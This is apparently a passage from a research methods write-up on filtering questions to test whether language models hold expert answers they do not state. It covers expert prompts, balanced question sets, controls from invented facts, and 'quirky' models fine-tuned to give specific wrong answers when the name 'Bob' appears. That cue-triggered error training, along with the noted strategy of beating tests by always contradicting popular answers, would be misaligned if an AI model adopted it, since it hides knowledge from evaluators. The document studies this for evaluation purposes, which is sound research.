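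If a model gives the lay answer, asking "What would an expert say?" might bring out the expert one. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that truthful writers share features of style and content, and that a model learns to represent them as a truthful "persona". They found that a probe could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model generated it, and that fine-tuning a model on some facts made it more truthful on topics outside the training set. If this hypothesis is right, mentioning an expert could switch the model to the truthful persona.

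The evidence on expert prompts is less encouraging. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed, citing work in which role prompts improved reasoning and a study by Zheng and others in which personas did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports a loss of accuracy. These studies had models play an expert rather than report what experts believe, and they were not about popular errors. They are still a good reason not to treat a model's reply to an expert prompt as its best answer.

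An expert's opinion in the prompt can also mislead a model. In Wei and colleagues' example, the user is a professor of mathematics who agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446.

The bigger problem for a filter is that expert prompts contain a hint. "What would an expert say?" suggests that the obvious answer may be wrong, and "What would an expert say that most people get wrong?" strongly implies that it is. On a two-option question, the model then only has to choose the less obvious option. Expert prompts therefore don't belong among the ten filtering wordings, which must not add information.

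Questions that divide lay people and experts can still be useful as a separate check if the researcher also tries the same prompts on questions where the popular answer is right. Suppose an expert prompt changes 70% of a model's lay answers to the expert answer. If it also makes the model abandon 60% of its correct answers on the other questions, much of the 70% could come from the model simply contradicting the popular view. If it changes only 5% of those correct answers, that explanation is much weaker. Also asking "What would most people say?" would show whether the model associates different answers with the two groups.

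### Adding questions on which everyone agrees

If lay people and experts disagree on every question in a two-option test, a model can score 100% by always rejecting the popular answer. It needs to know what lay people believe, but not any of the expert answers. Adding an equal number of questions on which lay people and experts agree cuts this score to 50%.

| Way of answering | Lay–expert questions only | Equal mixture |
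|---|---|---|
| Always give the popular answer | 0% | 50% |
| Always contradict the popular answer | 100% | 50% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always give the expert answer | 100% | 100% |

If a share s of the questions are lay–expert questions, a model that always contradicts the popular answer scores s, and one that always repeats it scores 1 − s. An equal mixture is the only one in which neither strategy beats a coin toss. The two halves still need separate scores, because a model could get 60% overall with 60% on both halves or with 20% on one and 100% on the other.

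The extra questions won't help if the model can tell the two kinds apart. A question about whether dogs have four legs doesn't look like a question about a myth, so a model could contradict popular beliefs only on questions that look like they are about myths. Changing one to three words in a TruthfulQA question, as Lin and colleagues did, produces much closer matches. Each half of the mixture should also have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, or the model can use the form of the answer as a clue.

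Questions on which lay people and experts agree also need to be filtered. If a model does worse on these than on the questions that divide the two groups, it may be contradicting popular beliefs, or it may not know the answers. Keeping only the agreed questions that it always answers correctly rules out the second explanation. This rule does no harm on these questions, because lay people and experts give the same answer.

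Open questions make contradicting the lay answer less effective even without this control. A model that knew only that the Sun isn't yellow, and picked evenly among white, orange and red, would be right a third of the time.

### Different wordings for filtering and evaluation

Selecting questions by the model's answers and then scoring those same answers overstates the model's accuracy. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of correctly answering each of ten wordings of a question. It will get all ten right 11% of the time, so some of these questions will pass an "always correct" filter. On those questions, its accuracy will be 100% on the wordings used for filtering but 80% on new ones.

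The same thing happens in the recoverable group. Every question in it has at least one answer that matches the expert's, so a method that tried all ten wordings would be certain to find a match. Using new wordings avoids this. The researcher can also run the filter on the new wordings afterwards and report how many questions would have changed groups.

Adding new wordings can itself make a probe perform worse. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, compared probes on Mistral-7B under a single template and under a mixture of ten or more. They measured how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful baseline each probe closed. For CCS, which uses no labels, the share fell from 67% with one template to about zero with the mixture, while for the best supervised probe it fell only from 87% to 83%. A label-free method may therefore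 fail because the wordings vary between questions, even if it would succeed with a uniform format. Using one format for all the questions in each evaluation run, and repeating the run with other formats, would distinguish this failure from an inability to find the truth even when the format is uniform.

The filter should also use different evidence from the method being evaluated. If a researcher uses a probe to decide which questions the model knows and then evaluates a similar probe on those questions, the evaluation contains only questions on which such probes work. The same problem arises with P(True) and any method that compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

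A filter result applies only to the model that was tested. Wei and colleagues filtered the same 100,000 examples separately for each model, so each model had its own training set. This is sensible for training but makes models harder to compare, because one model's remaining questions may be easier than another's. Comparing models only on the questions that passed the filter for all of them solves this but leaves a smaller set. If 60% of the questions pass independently for each of three models, only 22% pass for all three.

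### Controls with invented and recent facts

Questions about invented things can show how often the filter accepts a guess. A researcher could make up the names of 100 stars, ask the model what colour each is, and choose the "expert answer" at random. The model can't know any of these answers, so every question the filter puts in the default expert or recoverable group is a false acceptance. If the filter accepts none of the 100, the false acceptance rate for such questions is below about 3% (at 95% confidence).

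The rate for real questions could be quite different from the rate for invented ones. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts in their 2024 study of fine-tuning but decided against it because such facts may behave differently from real ones. A model asked about an invented star may reply that it has never heard of it, which would make the filter look stricter than it is. An invented star also has no popular wrong answer to compete with the model's guesses.

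Facts from after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, are a more natural control because they involve real names and ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues mention the cutoff as one reason a model can lack information. But a model can often predict a recent fact, such as the re-election of a popular mayor, and cutoff dates are not always exact. The best match for a lay–expert question would be one on which experts changed their minds after the cutoff, though there are probably too few of these to make a full set.

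### Models trained to make mistakes on cue

Testing for false rejections requires facts that a model holds but doesn't state. Mallen and colleagues created such cases by fine-tuning "quirky" models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name is "Bob". They trained eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, for 96 quirky models in total.

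Bob's mistakes are not just the opposite of the correct answers. Several resemble errors that people make:

| Questions | What the model treats as true when the prompt mentions Bob |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | it is the capital if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | it is in the north if its longitude is above zero |
| Did this author write this book? | the author is right if the first name is right |
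| Is this sum correct? | it is correct if the first digit is one too high |

If a model gives the right answer with Alice in the prompt, it must have had some way of reaching that answer, so a wrong answer with Bob is an elicitation failure. The researcher can tell this without a probe. The model could still guess correctly on a two-option question, so the Alice prompts also need several wordings.

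To test the filter, a researcher could keep Bob's name in every wording and count how many of these answers end up in the never recovered group. The share would probably be very high, since the model has learned to make the mistake whenever it sees the name. This would show how much a set of rewordings can miss when they all contain whatever causes the error.

Probes did better in this situation. Mallen and colleagues trained them on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. It closed about three-quarters of the gap between those two probes. The model's hidden states still contained the information when its output was wrong.

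CCS and a related label-free method closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Filtering can therefore affect a label-free method's results by changing its training questions as well as its test questions. Researchers should also report results for the method trained on the unfiltered set.

Quirky models are an imperfect match for models with popular misconceptions, because their mistakes come from fine-tuning on a clear cue, whereas a popular misconception comes from many texts and has no cue that turns it off. Mallen and colleagues found that the mistakes about capitals and authors were hard to teach. A probe trained on Bob's answers about capitals still had an AUROC of 0.89 for the correct answers, close to the 0.93 for Alice. One possible reason is that the largest city in a region is often its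 capital, so Alice and Bob agree on many questions. The capital and author sets look the most like ordinary factual mistakes, but the hemisphere questions are better for testing a filter, with corresponding AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87.

### Correcting the total for errors in the filter

The controls can help a researcher estimate how many facts a model holds, even if they can't show which individual questions the filter got wrong. Take the questions on which the model gives the lay answer by default. Let t be the true share for which it holds the expert answer, f the false acceptance rate and g the false rejection rate. The share r that the filter labels recoverable is then

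r = t(1 − g) + (1 − t)f, so t = (r − f)/(1 − f − g).

Suppose the filter labels 30% of these questions recoverable, and its false acceptance rate, estimated from invented facts, is 5%. The true share is 26% if there are no false rejections, 36% if the filter misses a quarter of the facts that the model holds, and 56% if it misses half. The estimate depends heavily on the false rejection rate, g, which is harder to measure than the false acceptance rate. The quirky models give an extreme value of g rather than a typical one.

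The never-recovered questions are still useful for evaluation. Canavan and colleagues argue that test sets containing only questions the model can answer make elicitation methods look better than they are. A researcher could therefore run the method on the never-recovered questions and record its confidence in each answer. High confidence in the lay answer would be a bad sign if the model really lacks the expert one, because a user without an answer key would have no warning that the answer is wrong. High confidence in the expert answer would suggest that the filter missed something the model knows, provided the method doesn't just contradict popular beliefs.

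### Matching the tests to the filter

| Test | Use in the filter | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of correct answers | identify the default expert group | option bias can look like knowledge |
| Re-elicitation with rewordings | separates recoverable expert answers from those never recovered | guesses, and hints in the wordings |
| Agreement between rewordings | shows how stable the default answer is once the key has identified it | a stable lay answer looks like a stable expert answer |
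| Semantic entropy | flags answers in the recoverable group that look like guesses | a low score doesn't show that the answer is right |
| P(True) for the expert and lay answers | gives a second check on the recoverable and never recovered groups | the model may repeat the popular error when it judges the answers |
| P(IK) and stated confidence | serve as a record for comparison, not a reason to keep or drop a question | high confidence in popular errors |
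| Scores from internal states | look for expert answers in the never recovered group | the probe may have learned something other than truth |
| Expert prompts | check the recoverable group, with agreed questions as a control | the prompt hints that the popular answer is wrong |
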